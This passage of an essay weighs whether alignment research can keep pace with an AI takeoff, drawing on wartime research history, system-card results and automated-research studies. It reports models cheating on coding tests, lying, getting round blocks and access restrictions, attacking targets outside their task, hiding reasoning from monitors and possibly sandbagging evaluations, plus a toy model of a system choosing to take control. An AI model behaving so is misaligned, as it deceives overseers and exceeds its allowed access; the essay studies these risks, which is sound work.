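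If Trammell is right, whether alignment research finishes in time depends on which field has the longer chain. Alignment research could have a chain of ten years and still finish in time if capability research had one of twelve. Trammell doesn't claim that such limits will necessarily delay an explosion in AI research. He also thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held technology back more than any difficulty in dividing the work, which is a point against Soares. But he says that hardly anyone has studied how far research can be divided. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Someone could try this with an alignment problem, but it would reveal little about the problems that worry Soares most, because nobody yet knows how to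 define them well.

### Research under a deadline

Soares's examples of serial work all come from mathematics and theory. One reader objected that engineers can divide their work much more easily, citing the speed of technological progress in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Once somebody has worked that out, a huge number of engineers could help.

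The American research effort in the Second World War is a good test, because the government had plenty of money and a pressing deadline. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) organised it. The atomic bomb is the best case for the optimists. Chemists in Germany discovered uranium fission at the end of 1938. In October 1941 President Roosevelt told OSRD to go ahead with work on a weapon, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, less than four years later.

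Money shortened the work in two ways. By May 1942 there were five possible methods of producing material for a bomb, and OSRD pursued them all at once. If each had needed a year's trial, testing them in turn could have taken five years. The scientists leading the work also proposed building pilot plants for all five methods before anyone had proved that they worked, and the Army began construction. Engineers would normally prove a method before building a plant, but only to avoid wasting money on a useless one. A project with enough money can accept that waste to save time. So some of the steps that seem to have to happen in order may be done that way only out of ordinary caution about spending.

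Penicillin is a harder case, because two programmes worked on the same drug under the same deadline and only one succeeded. Companies tried to get more penicillin from the mould that makes it. Their monthly output rose from about 40 million units in 1942, enough for 40 patients, to nearly 650 billion in June 1945, enough for 650,000. Meanwhile, chemists tried to work out the molecule's structure and build it artificially. They had promised results within months but never found a practical method. TIME's *Science* reported that a thousand chemists in 39 laboratories spent an estimated $20 million on the problem, about as much as OSRD spent on fission research before it handed that work to the Army.

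The chemist John Sheehan eventually found a way to synthesize penicillin. He took up the problem in 1948 and solved it in 1957, according to his obituary in The Scientist, *John C. Sheehan*. Short (2021), in *Antibacterial Warfare*, attributes much of the wartime delay to the difficulty of working out one part of the molecule, the beta-lactam ring. Chemists needed to know the structure before they could plan a synthesis, so these were dependent steps of the kind Soares describes, and a thousand people could not complete them by the end of the war.

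But the chemists also had problems that better management might have solved. Gross and Sampat mention poor sharing of information between the British and American teams, and a shortage of penicillin for experiments. OSRD closed the programme once natural penicillin was plentiful, so nobody knows how much longer the thousand chemists would have taken. The successful programme also supports the argument for a craft, because companies could grow the mould and doctors could treat patients before the chemists had worked out penicillin's structure. However, the doctors could see whether a patient recovered, and they reported on more than 10,000 cases. Alignment researchers have no equally clear sign of success, and if they fail with a sufficiently powerful system, they may not survive to learn from it.

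The search for a malaria drug shows that even easily divided work may miss its deadline. OSRD's medical committee supported animal tests of more than 14,000 compounds. The search produced chloroquine, which became a very important treatment after the war but came too late to be used during it. The Army relied instead on atabrine, which was already sold before the war.

All these programmes drew on science that existed before the war. OSRD's head, Vannevar Bush, spoke of a "backlog" of earlier discoveries (R Street Institute, *The Auspicious History — and Future — of Basic Science Research*). His deputy, James Conant, wrote that research in a crisis has to use "the basic knowledge at hand" (quoted in Gross and Sampat, *Crisis Innovation*, 2022). Bush was campaigning for public funding of basic research at the time, so he had a motive to stress its importance. But the First World War fits the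 same pattern, since Mills and Mills (2014) found that most of its best-known technologies were adapted from peacetime civilian ones.

So the wartime record mostly supports the reply to Soares's critic. A deadline and a large budget work well when scientists already understand the basic principles. Fission is a partial exception, since physicists were still measuring its fundamental constants in 1940, yet they moved quickly once they could study it directly. Alignment researchers can now study AI systems directly too, but the physicists understood how a chain reaction would work before they built a bomb. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post expects the opposite for AI, with people building a superintelligence before they understand even roughly what it consists of.

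### Which kinds of alignment research have long chains

The research with the longest chains of steps that must be done in order tries to develop a theory of minds and goals before anyone builds the dangerous systems. Researchers have to find the right concepts, prove things with them, discover where they fail and start again. If Soares is right that we need such a theory to point an advanced AI reliably at any chosen task, extra money during a takeoff will help little, and the number of years available will matter most.

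The chains of steps that must be done in order are shortest in research that improves existing methods, such as testing models for bad behaviour, retraining them and building monitors for them. Many teams can do this work at once, and developers can fund several approaches before they know which will work, as OSRD did with fission. A large budget could then make up for a short takeoff. But each round of testing has to wait for a new model, and this research is enough only if practical methods can solve alignment without a theory of why they work.

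Interpretability could be either parallel or serial work. If the methods that work on today's networks carry over to later ones, thousands of people can apply them at the same time. If each new design requires new concepts, each will add another serial stage of research.

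## Whether early systems reveal the problems of later ones

Thousands of people can test, retrain and monitor AI models at the same time, and a slow takeoff would give them a series of increasingly capable models to work on. But an extra year of this work helps only if what they learn from weaker models applies to the later ones that could do irreparable harm.

### The argument from iteration

People who expect to solve alignment along the way usually have a process of repeated correction in mind. Developers build a model, find out what is wrong with it, fix it, and use what they learned to build the next one. This argument has five premises:

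1. Misalignment shows itself in systems too weak to do irreparable harm.
2. People notice it.
3. Their fix removes the fault and doesn't merely hide it.
4. The fix still works on stronger systems.
5. People finish each round of finding and fixing before the next generation of models arrives.

If each premise independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be 59 percent. But the premises only have to hold for faults that would be fatal in the last models before the point of no return, because those faults can't be corrected later. A fault that everyone misses in a weak model does little damage, and somebody may find it in the next model.

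Adrià Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can recover from many failures because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. He gives three reasons in a passage quoted by Transformer: a new model needs a lot of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has been extremely smooth. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, a dangerous fault should first appear in a mild form. Jan Leike also expects developers to improve their safeguards step by step as the models improve. In a debate published as *Will we get alignment by default?*, Garriga-Alonso argued that this could continue up to superintelligence, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. His opponent replied that people may get only one attempt, and that current methods are too weak to scale.

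### Faults that appear only in stronger systems

Many faults have appeared early. *Alignment is not solved* lists several in the first models that developers trained heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results it gets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and its successor o3 often lied. These models were too weak to do irreparable harm, and developers had time to improve later ones.

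Researchers can also produce a fault on purpose. They train a model to be misaligned, or put an ordinary one in an artificial situation that brings out bad behaviour, and then try different treatments. They call this "model organisms" research, after the fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments. Evan Hubinger values it because it lets researchers practise. They know what the fault is, so they can measure whether a treatment removes it.

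Small models don't always have the faults of large ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested twelve open-source models for the general malice that can follow training on insecure code, using more than a million responses. Only two showed it consistently when the researchers repeated the training, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models. Someone who studied only the smaller ones could have concluded that the problem barely existed. But the effect did appear in models that were not yet dangerous, and the researchers found that developers could prevent it by stopping the training early, because the models usually learned the task before they turned malicious.

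The faults that worry pessimists most may not appear until a system could succeed in taking control. Suppose a misaligned system values control at 100, being left to run as it is at 10, and being caught and shut down at 0. It gains by making an attempt only if its chance of success is above 10 percent. If that chance is 2, 5, 9 and 14 percent in four successive generations, the first three behave well and the fourth tries to take over. Behaviour changes suddenly even though ability has grown smoothly. Dario Amodei also expects problems to become more likely when systems become more powerful than people, because they can then do many more things, including hiding what they have done.

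This example assumes that every generation judges its chances correctly. A real system might overestimate them and make a clumsy attempt too early, which would be a very useful warning. In *Alignment will happen by default; what's next?*, Garriga-Alonso also asks why models would suddenly start thinking about taking over if they never have before, even though their training data contains the idea. Good behaviour so far doesn't answer the pessimists, since a system waiting for its chance would behave well too. The absence of such thoughts from models' written reasoning is better evidence, because a model that had them would probably have written some down. This evidence is weaker the more control models have over what they write.

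### Models that recognise tests

Developers can try to bring out dangerous behaviour early by putting a model in a simulation where it seems able to get away with misbehaving. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. The table compares some of the model's results with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. The results are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

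| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried again or found a way round after a second AI blocked its action | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |

These are large improvements. OpenAI built the tests with the blocked action and the access restriction after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have trained on them. It developed the test with the planted target after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. OpenAI says it didn't build any training exercises to imitate that test. This is about the best evidence for the argument from iteration that a company could hope for. People noticed a fault, and the next model did much better in situations it had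 not trained on.

However, Astra often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran it through six simulated environments. At the second-highest effort setting, Astra mentioned in 41.1 percent of samples that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra did so in 50.6 percent of samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, both because Astra so often suspected a test and because Apollo had only three days to test it.

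Tests can still reveal misbehaviour when a model recognises half of them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of cases when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises half of 1,000 tests at random, researchers should still see about five failures instead of ten. OpenAI compared two models, Astra and Sol, on simulated versions of more than 54,000 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out the cases in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol.

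But models probably recognise some tests more easily than others. Ordinary work rarely gives a model the chance to disable all monitoring or copy itself to the outside world, so a simulated chance to do so is easier to recognise than a simulated coding task. Researchers would then have good evidence about everyday faults but very little about the ones that matter most. A model can also suspect a test without writing that down, in which case leaving out the tests with recorded suspicions doesn't solve the problem.

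Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked outside targets in simulated cybersecurity exercises, and that it often considered whether the exercise was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the exercise is simulated, the result is weaker evidence that it would attack real targets. The institute didn't know how far this explained the attacks and was running more experiments to find out.

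### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can also look for misalignment in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this became harder with Astra, even as its scores on alignment tests improved. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. In one test, Astra wrote considerably less reasoning when OpenAI told it that a monitor would be reading it, even though OpenAI hadn't asked it to hide anything.

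Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did much better in several tests, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI also stressed that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. These results show that Astra can hide things, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would choose to. But OpenAI admitted that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. This is a problem for the argument from iteration, which relies on evaluations to find out what needs fixing.

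People disagree about how to interpret the two trends together. OpenAI takes the better test results as some evidence that Astra's alignment carries over to new situations. One critic writes in *GPT-6 Astra* that some of the model's "better aligned" behaviour may be a warning sign. Both views are consistent with a model that misbehaves less often in tests and reveals less about why. The Stack reported that OpenAI's chief scientist also gave a public warning. OpenAI says it will accept only a limited further loss of monitorability unless it has new ways to show that alignment carries over.

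The absence of written thoughts about taking over was therefore better evidence for Garriga-Alonso's argument in 2025 than it is now. If the trend continues, researchers will learn less from each extra month with the newest models than they did from a month with older ones.

### Problems that nobody would find in time

Two people on an online forum argued about whether a slow takeoff makes alignment easier at all. One held that the hard alignment problems are those where it isn't obvious that anything is wrong, and that they stay hard however slow the takeoff is. For example, a buyer may be pleased with an air conditioner that cools the room it is in and never realise that it draws hot air into the far corners of the house. The other replied that years of testing would reveal some problems that weeks of testing would miss.

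The pessimist answered with a toy model. In it, a group of people with fixed skills can find 80 percent of a system's problems if they have enough time, and will never find the rest because they don't know what to look for. They find half of the findable problems in the first week, another quarter in the next two weeks, an eighth in the four weeks after that, and so on. The last column in the table below, which is not part of his model, assumes that ten of the problems are fatal, that all ten are findable, and that the group's chance of finding each one is independent of the others.

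| Time spent looking | Share of all problems found | Chance that the group has found all ten fatal ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 40% | 0.1% |
| 7 weeks | 70% | 26% |
| 31 weeks | 77.5% | 73% |
| 127 weeks | 79.4% | 92% |

The pessimist pointed out that the share of problems found rises little after the first few months. About a fifth of the problems are still undiscovered after more than two years, and one fatal problem among them is enough for disaster. He said a slow takeoff can help much only if the extra time would reveal every fatal problem.

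His opponent said that this standard was too strict. People don't know how many fatal problems are impossible to find. If there is some chance that the number is zero, extra time has some value, because it might let them find the last fatal problem. The pessimist thought it would be a miracle if the number were zero, and treated the chance as too small to matter.

The reply is correct but incomplete, and the last column shows that extra time can help considerably. If there is only a 10 percent chance that all ten fatal problems are findable, looking for 127 weeks instead of seven raises the chance of finding them all from about 2.6 to 9.2 percent, although the share of problems found rises by only nine percentage points. If the chance that they are all findable is one in a thousand, the same extra time adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. So the two disagree mainly about how likely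 it is that some fatal problem is impossible to find, and neither offered a way to estimate this.

The toy model also assumes that people's skills stay constant. During a long takeoff, new researchers would join the field and invent new methods, so they might find problems in the third year that nobody could find in the first. The pessimist agreed that extra time helps people build mathematical tools for understanding what happens inside a system, and he thought these tools could reveal problems that no amount of trial and error would. But he doubted that weak AI systems would help much with building them, since researchers can test a theory of goal-directed systems almost as well on other examples that already exist. If he is right, a year before the takeoff is about as useful for this research as a year during it.

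### Whether a fix is real and carries over

When developers train a model to stop behaving badly, they reward it for behaviour that looks good to them. The model can earn that reward by no longer behaving badly, or by behaving badly only where the developers won't see it. If their tests can't distinguish these outcomes, the training will reward both equally. This is why many researchers don't want developers to penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because that might only teach it to write something else. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra. Yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

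*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines how a fix can seem reliable but be fragile. Midtraining is a stage in which developers train a model on documents about how it should behave, before they train it to carry out tasks. The researchers invented a world in which an AI chooses crews for trading ships. They trained a model on many documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

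The researchers then repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, changed to favour profit over the charter. The new model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation, however, the two models knew the charter equally well and endorsed it about equally often. A developer who only asked the new model about its principles would not have noticed that it rarely acted on them.

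The experiment shows that a model's statements about its values can stay the same after those values have stopped guiding its actions. It doesn't show that training teaches concealment, because nobody trained this model to deceive anyone. Baines and colleagues also warn that companies may use better methods than those the researchers could reconstruct from public information.

A fix also has to keep working after the later training that makes a model more capable. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples with reinforcement learning, the charter documents made much less difference. With examples, the documents added 34 percentage points to the rate at which another model followed the charter, but they added only 8 with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the profitable crew.

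*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. It reports that larger chat models showed little harmful behaviour when trained by reinforcement learning in a setting that rewarded it. To test whether size or earlier safety training was responsible, the paper repeats the experiment with two models of about 7 billion parameters that had no safety training. Both behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models. This is because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already tries, and a model with safety training rarely tries the harmful options. An early fix can therefore protect a model during later training, although the effect depended on the design of the environment and could reverse.

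Neither experiment tested whether a fix carries over from one generation of models to a stronger one. The record so far is fairly good, since the retraining that stopped Claude models from resorting to blackmail kept working in later versions. But it is patchy even within a single model. Astra's improved behaviour carried over to a new situation in OpenAI's test, where it never attacked the planted target. It carried over only partly to the British institute's exercises, which also tested whether it would stay within its task during a difficult cybersecurity problem. There it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

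A larger change in how developers build models could make existing fixes useless. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about "looped Transformers", networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their thinking without writing it down. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture is not the reason for Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The experts cited in the article were worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Any safety method that depends on reading that reasoning would then stop working.

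Superhuman ability is the largest change. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for using AI to oversee stronger AI had worked better than he expected. But he thinks many things start to break down once models are "qualitatively very superhuman". Nobody can test whether the methods still work on such models until they exist.

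### Time for each round

Each round of correction must include time to confirm that the result can be trusted. Apollo had only three days with Astra, too few for a firm conclusion, and the British institute didn't complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra through long tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its report that finding no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The checking was clearly unfinished when Astra was released, though this doesn't mean that the model was unsafe.

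Rounds may also get longer as models improve. If models recognise crude simulations, researchers have to build more realistic ones, and if models work on tasks that last for weeks, a full test of their behaviour may take weeks too. Meanwhile, an accelerating takeoff shortens the time between generations. But AI may also shorten the rounds, since *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI systems can already reduce some known faults. This helps most with faults that people have noticed and can measure.

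### Arnold's argument about smooth takeoffs

Raymond Arnold thinks a takeoff could go smoothly at every stage and still end badly. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, he grants nearly all of the optimists' assumptions. He supposes that experiments on AI of near-human ability teach people a good deal about somewhat superhuman AI, that the first superintelligent systems are fairly nice, that people keep some control over them, and that defensive technology stops any system that tries to improve itself explosively. The scenario lacks only a full solution to alignment, which would let people safely rely on AI of any strength. Arnold guesses that most biological humans would then die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years.

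His reason is that it isn't enough for the first generations of AI to be nice. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and sooner or later some of them will try to take as many resources as they can, as will their copies. As long as the solar system has plenty of unused matter and energy, everyone else can live alongside them. Once those run out, the systems that take the most will displace those that hold back, and ordinary people will be far too slow to compete. If one AI in a million behaves this way at first, and the number of such AIs doubles every year relative to the rest, they will be about half of the total after twenty years.

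Stopping this would take a safeguard that could permanently restrain every such system without suppressing everything else of value. Arnold accepts that superintelligent systems might agree to build one, but they would have to do it while the systems that care about anything people value are still dominant. Such systems think so fast that a one-year delay could amount to hundreds or thousands of years of change. He concludes that even if everything else goes well, people need to solve some hard alignment problems thoroughly and early in the takeoff.

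This objection differs from the claim that early systems hide their faults. People could succeed at each round of correction and still run out of time before solving the problem for the strongest systems. Until then, things would still seem to be going well.

One reader replied that somebody who saw the first steam engines in 1712 could not have foreseen their consequences, and that trying to plan so far ahead may make things worse. He had seen no plausible alternative to muddling through, though he didn't claim it was likely to work. Another weakness is that software can copy itself exactly, so digital minds need not drift as living things do. Arnold notes that a superintelligent system could choose to remove its own temptation to take from weaker beings. He answers that one lineage choosing otherwise would be enough, but this is convincing only if nobody is strong enough to stop that lineage.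 Arnold is moderately confident in the argument and considers its optimistic starting assumptions very unrealistic.

Arnold leaves aside people who hope to use AI to finish solving alignment and then rely on safe superintelligence. Carlsmith's standard for a solution depends on that hope, since it counts on the first safe superintelligent agents to help align stronger systems. If that help comes early enough, it could produce the safeguard Arnold wants. In Arnold's scenario it doesn't come in time, because people can't trust any system clever enough to solve the problem.

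## Whether AI can do the alignment research in time

AI shortens a takeoff by speeding up the research that makes AI more capable, but the same systems could also speed up alignment research. A one-year takeoff might then contain as much alignment research as ten years do now. Whether that is enough depends on how much of each kind of research remains and on which kind speeds up more.

### The condition

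Let *C* be the capability progress still to come in the takeoff and *W* the alignment work still to do. Both are in years at today's pace, so *C* = 10 means progress that would take ten years if research continued at its present speed. If AI makes capability research *c* times as fast as today and alignment research *a* times as fast, the takeoff lasts *C*/*c* years and the alignment work takes *W*/*a* years. The work fits into the takeoff if

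**W/a ≤ C/c**

So *a*/*c* must be at least *W*/*C*. If alignment has half as many years of work left as capabilities, alignment research has to speed up at least half as much as capability research. How long the takeoff lasts in calendar time then doesn't matter, as long as AI speeds up every part of the work.

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* = 10, *c* = 10 and *W* = 5. The takeoff lasts one year. The table shows how long the alignment work takes.

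| Speed-up of alignment research (*a*) | If AI speeds up all five years of work | If AI can't speed up one of the five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 years | 2 years |
| 5 | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 10 | 6 months | 1.4 years |
| 100 | 18 days | 1.04 years |

A fivefold speed-up is just enough if it applies to all the work, and a fourfold one finishes three months late. If AI can't speed up a fifth of the work, even a tenfold speed-up of the rest finishes almost five months late. No speed-up of the rest would be enough, because that fifth takes a whole year. More help from AI can then make the alignment work finish even later relative to the takeoff. If AI sped up both the takeoff and the alignment work twentyfold instead of tenfold, the takeoff would last six months, while the alignment work would still take more than a year. The fifth that AI can't speed up might consist of serial steps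 like those in Soares's toy model, tests that take months to run, or negotiations between governments.

The condition is also too weak if the usable window ends before the takeoff does. *C* should then include only the progress up to the point of no return. If that point comes after six of the ten years of progress, the window is about seven months and *a* has to be at least 8.3.

METR's estimates provide some evidence about *c*. They imply that progress at Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. There is less evidence about *a*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI. They tested the narrower question of whether AI agents can find ways to reduce known faults in other models.

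### Anthropic's study of August 2026

The later version of this study has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, tried to repair ten faults, one at a time, in small models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals.

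For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the faulty model for about half an hour on a single chip. The agent then posted the model's score on a forum the other agents could read, and tried again. The agents could not use test questions as training data or copy the answers of a more capable model. Another copy of Claude read their code to enforce these rules.

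A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that it closed. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of a method's scores across them, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third has an ordinary average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40 percent. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

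The agents improved the scores for all ten faults and, according to Anthropic, closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. The top method for every fault also helped on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always reduced the fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. However, when agents had only one benchmark to work on, the methods they found didn't carry over to other tests. People would therefore need several good benchmarks for a fault before they could assign it to agents like these.

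Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and scored in the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

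Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see their scores and try again, while the humans couldn't. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about three points, the top one would probably appear about eight points better than it was. The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which human proposals they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for the average human proposal, but according to Anthropic their best method beat the best human one by only 20 percent.

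The agents' clearest advantage was cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working 6.4 hours each cost about $130, and a researcher working the full eight hours cost $1,200. The difference in calendar time was smaller, though only the agents' hours included running the experiments. The study therefore doesn't provide a value for *a*.

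Chen and colleagues gave the agents one human idea to start from in each of 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30, and found no measurable difference in scores. Human ideas still mattered, since every agent had read the same published research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique. The agents were mainly refining what people had discovered, which is useful but may not supply the new concepts that Soares thinks alignment needs.

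In another experiment, a weaker model tried to align a stronger one, as AI would have to do during a takeoff. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. These percentages come from an audit that covered only ten faults, and Sonnet 5 spent the 60 hours trying to raise the model's score on the same kind of audit. The similar scores therefore don't show that the two versions were about equally well aligned overall.

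In earlier Anthropic studies, AI agents also succeeded on problems with a clear score. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise superhuman AI. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that the agents outperformed human researchers on this problem, and concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical. But according to The Decoder, the results vanished in production, so a method that succeeds on a research problem may not help with the systems companies build.

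### Research without a score to improve

The same model did much worse on research questions that had no score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent had written.

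The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents began with ideas much like the original researchers', tested them on small or artificial datasets, found little, and presented the failures as substantial findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their work, and those systems identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same problems.

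Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, the scores were low enough that a fairer review would probably have reached the same verdict.

These results suggest that *a* depends heavily on how much of the remaining alignment work comes with a score. They don't show that *a* is smaller than *c*, because capability research also requires people to choose good questions and abandon bad ideas. An AI that can't do this slows both fields. But capability researchers may be able to get further by improving scores alone.

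### How much work a few months could contain

Future AI systems may not have these weaknesses. A commenter on an online forum calculated how much alignment research a company could do if its AI surpassed top human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy, and sincerely tried to do the work well. He assumed that copies of the AI, each working 50 times as fast as a person, could supply three million years of labour each year, and that the company spent a fifth of it on alignment.

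That fifth is 600,000 years of labour a year, the output of 12,000 copies working at 50 times human speed, which he rounded to 10,000 copies. In two months they would do what 10,000 top experts could do in about eight years, and in six months what those experts could do in 25. Two months would therefore supply about eight times the 10,000 person-years of work that Dearnaley estimated the field had done so far. The commenter expected the real amount to be larger because the AI would keep improving. He concluded that things would probably go well from there unless the takeoff was very fast or alignment was very difficult.

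The assumption about speed matters as much as the one about numbers. A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast can do 25 years of thinking in six months. This is a strong reply to Soares if his 25-year chains consist of thinking, but a much weaker one if each step has to wait for an experiment.

A fifth of the labour might also be enough for *a* to exceed *c*, since each speed-up is relative to the field's present size, and the same added labour can speed up a smaller field more. If 1,000 people work on alignment today and 10,000 on capabilities, the AI would multiply the labour in alignment by 600 and in capabilities by only 240. Both fields would speed up by much less than those multiples.

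The commenter's calculation assumed trustworthy AI, but he didn't claim that companies would have it. He put the chance that systems of this ability would secretly work against their developers at about 40 percent if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. His opponent said that the calculation begged the question by starting with aligned AI. It does have that limit, but it still narrows the disagreement. If the calculation is roughly right, people need to align AI of about human ability, and then have several months to use it.

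### Carlsmith's plan for automating the work

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* examines how people might build AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after the "minimum viable product" that a company releases first. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the MVP, and that it is probably much easier. He also expects that any AI able to take control from people would be able to do alignment research at this level, so somebody will probably have AI capable of the work before it is too late. The risk is that they won't get it to do the work safely, or will have too little time left to use it.

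Carlsmith's main worry about AI systems that aren't working against people is that people may not be able to tell good research from bad. Developers need to tell the two apart to train AI to do research and to decide whether to rely on the results. He divides research by how people check it.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a score has improved | Making a model less sycophantic |
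| Normal science | Use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether weak supervision brings out a stronger model's abilities |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Judging whether a safety plan covers the serious dangers |

The August study belongs in the top row. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science too, because people have a good record of judging it, and alignment researchers can experiment on AI models much more freely than neuroscientists can on brains. He is most worried about conceptual research, because philosophers and political thinkers still disagree about old questions, which suggests that people are poor at recognising correct answers they can't test.

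He therefore proposes to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. For example, developers could train an AI on physics without showing it recent results in string theory. They could then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory by themselves, can use the AI to reproduce those results. If some method of questioning the AI lets them do this reliably, the same method might help people check alignment research that they can't judge by themselves. Thousands of automated researchers could try many such methods.

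The plan is promising because Carlsmith doubts that building an alignment MVP requires any major conceptual advance that people can't test, though he admits he could be wrong. The time needed depends heavily on how much of the work is conceptual. In the earlier illustration, suppose that *a* is 10 for work that people can check easily and only 2 for conceptual work. If one of the five years of work is conceptual, the job takes about 11 months and fits into the takeoff, but if two are, it takes almost 16 months and doesn't fit.

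### Results that are hard to check

Poor checking would slow capability research too, which Carlsmith finds somewhat reassuring. Companies want AI that can do biology or plan a business, so they have good commercial reasons to solve the problem. But they may solve it too late, because a company might automate AI research first during a takeoff and leave biology for later. The consequences of mistakes also differ, because a company can repeat a training run ruined by flawed capability research but may not get a second chance if flawed alignment research leads it to trust a dangerous system. One reader of his essay added that companies can ultimately judge capability research by the revenue it brings in, while alignment research always depends on human judgement.

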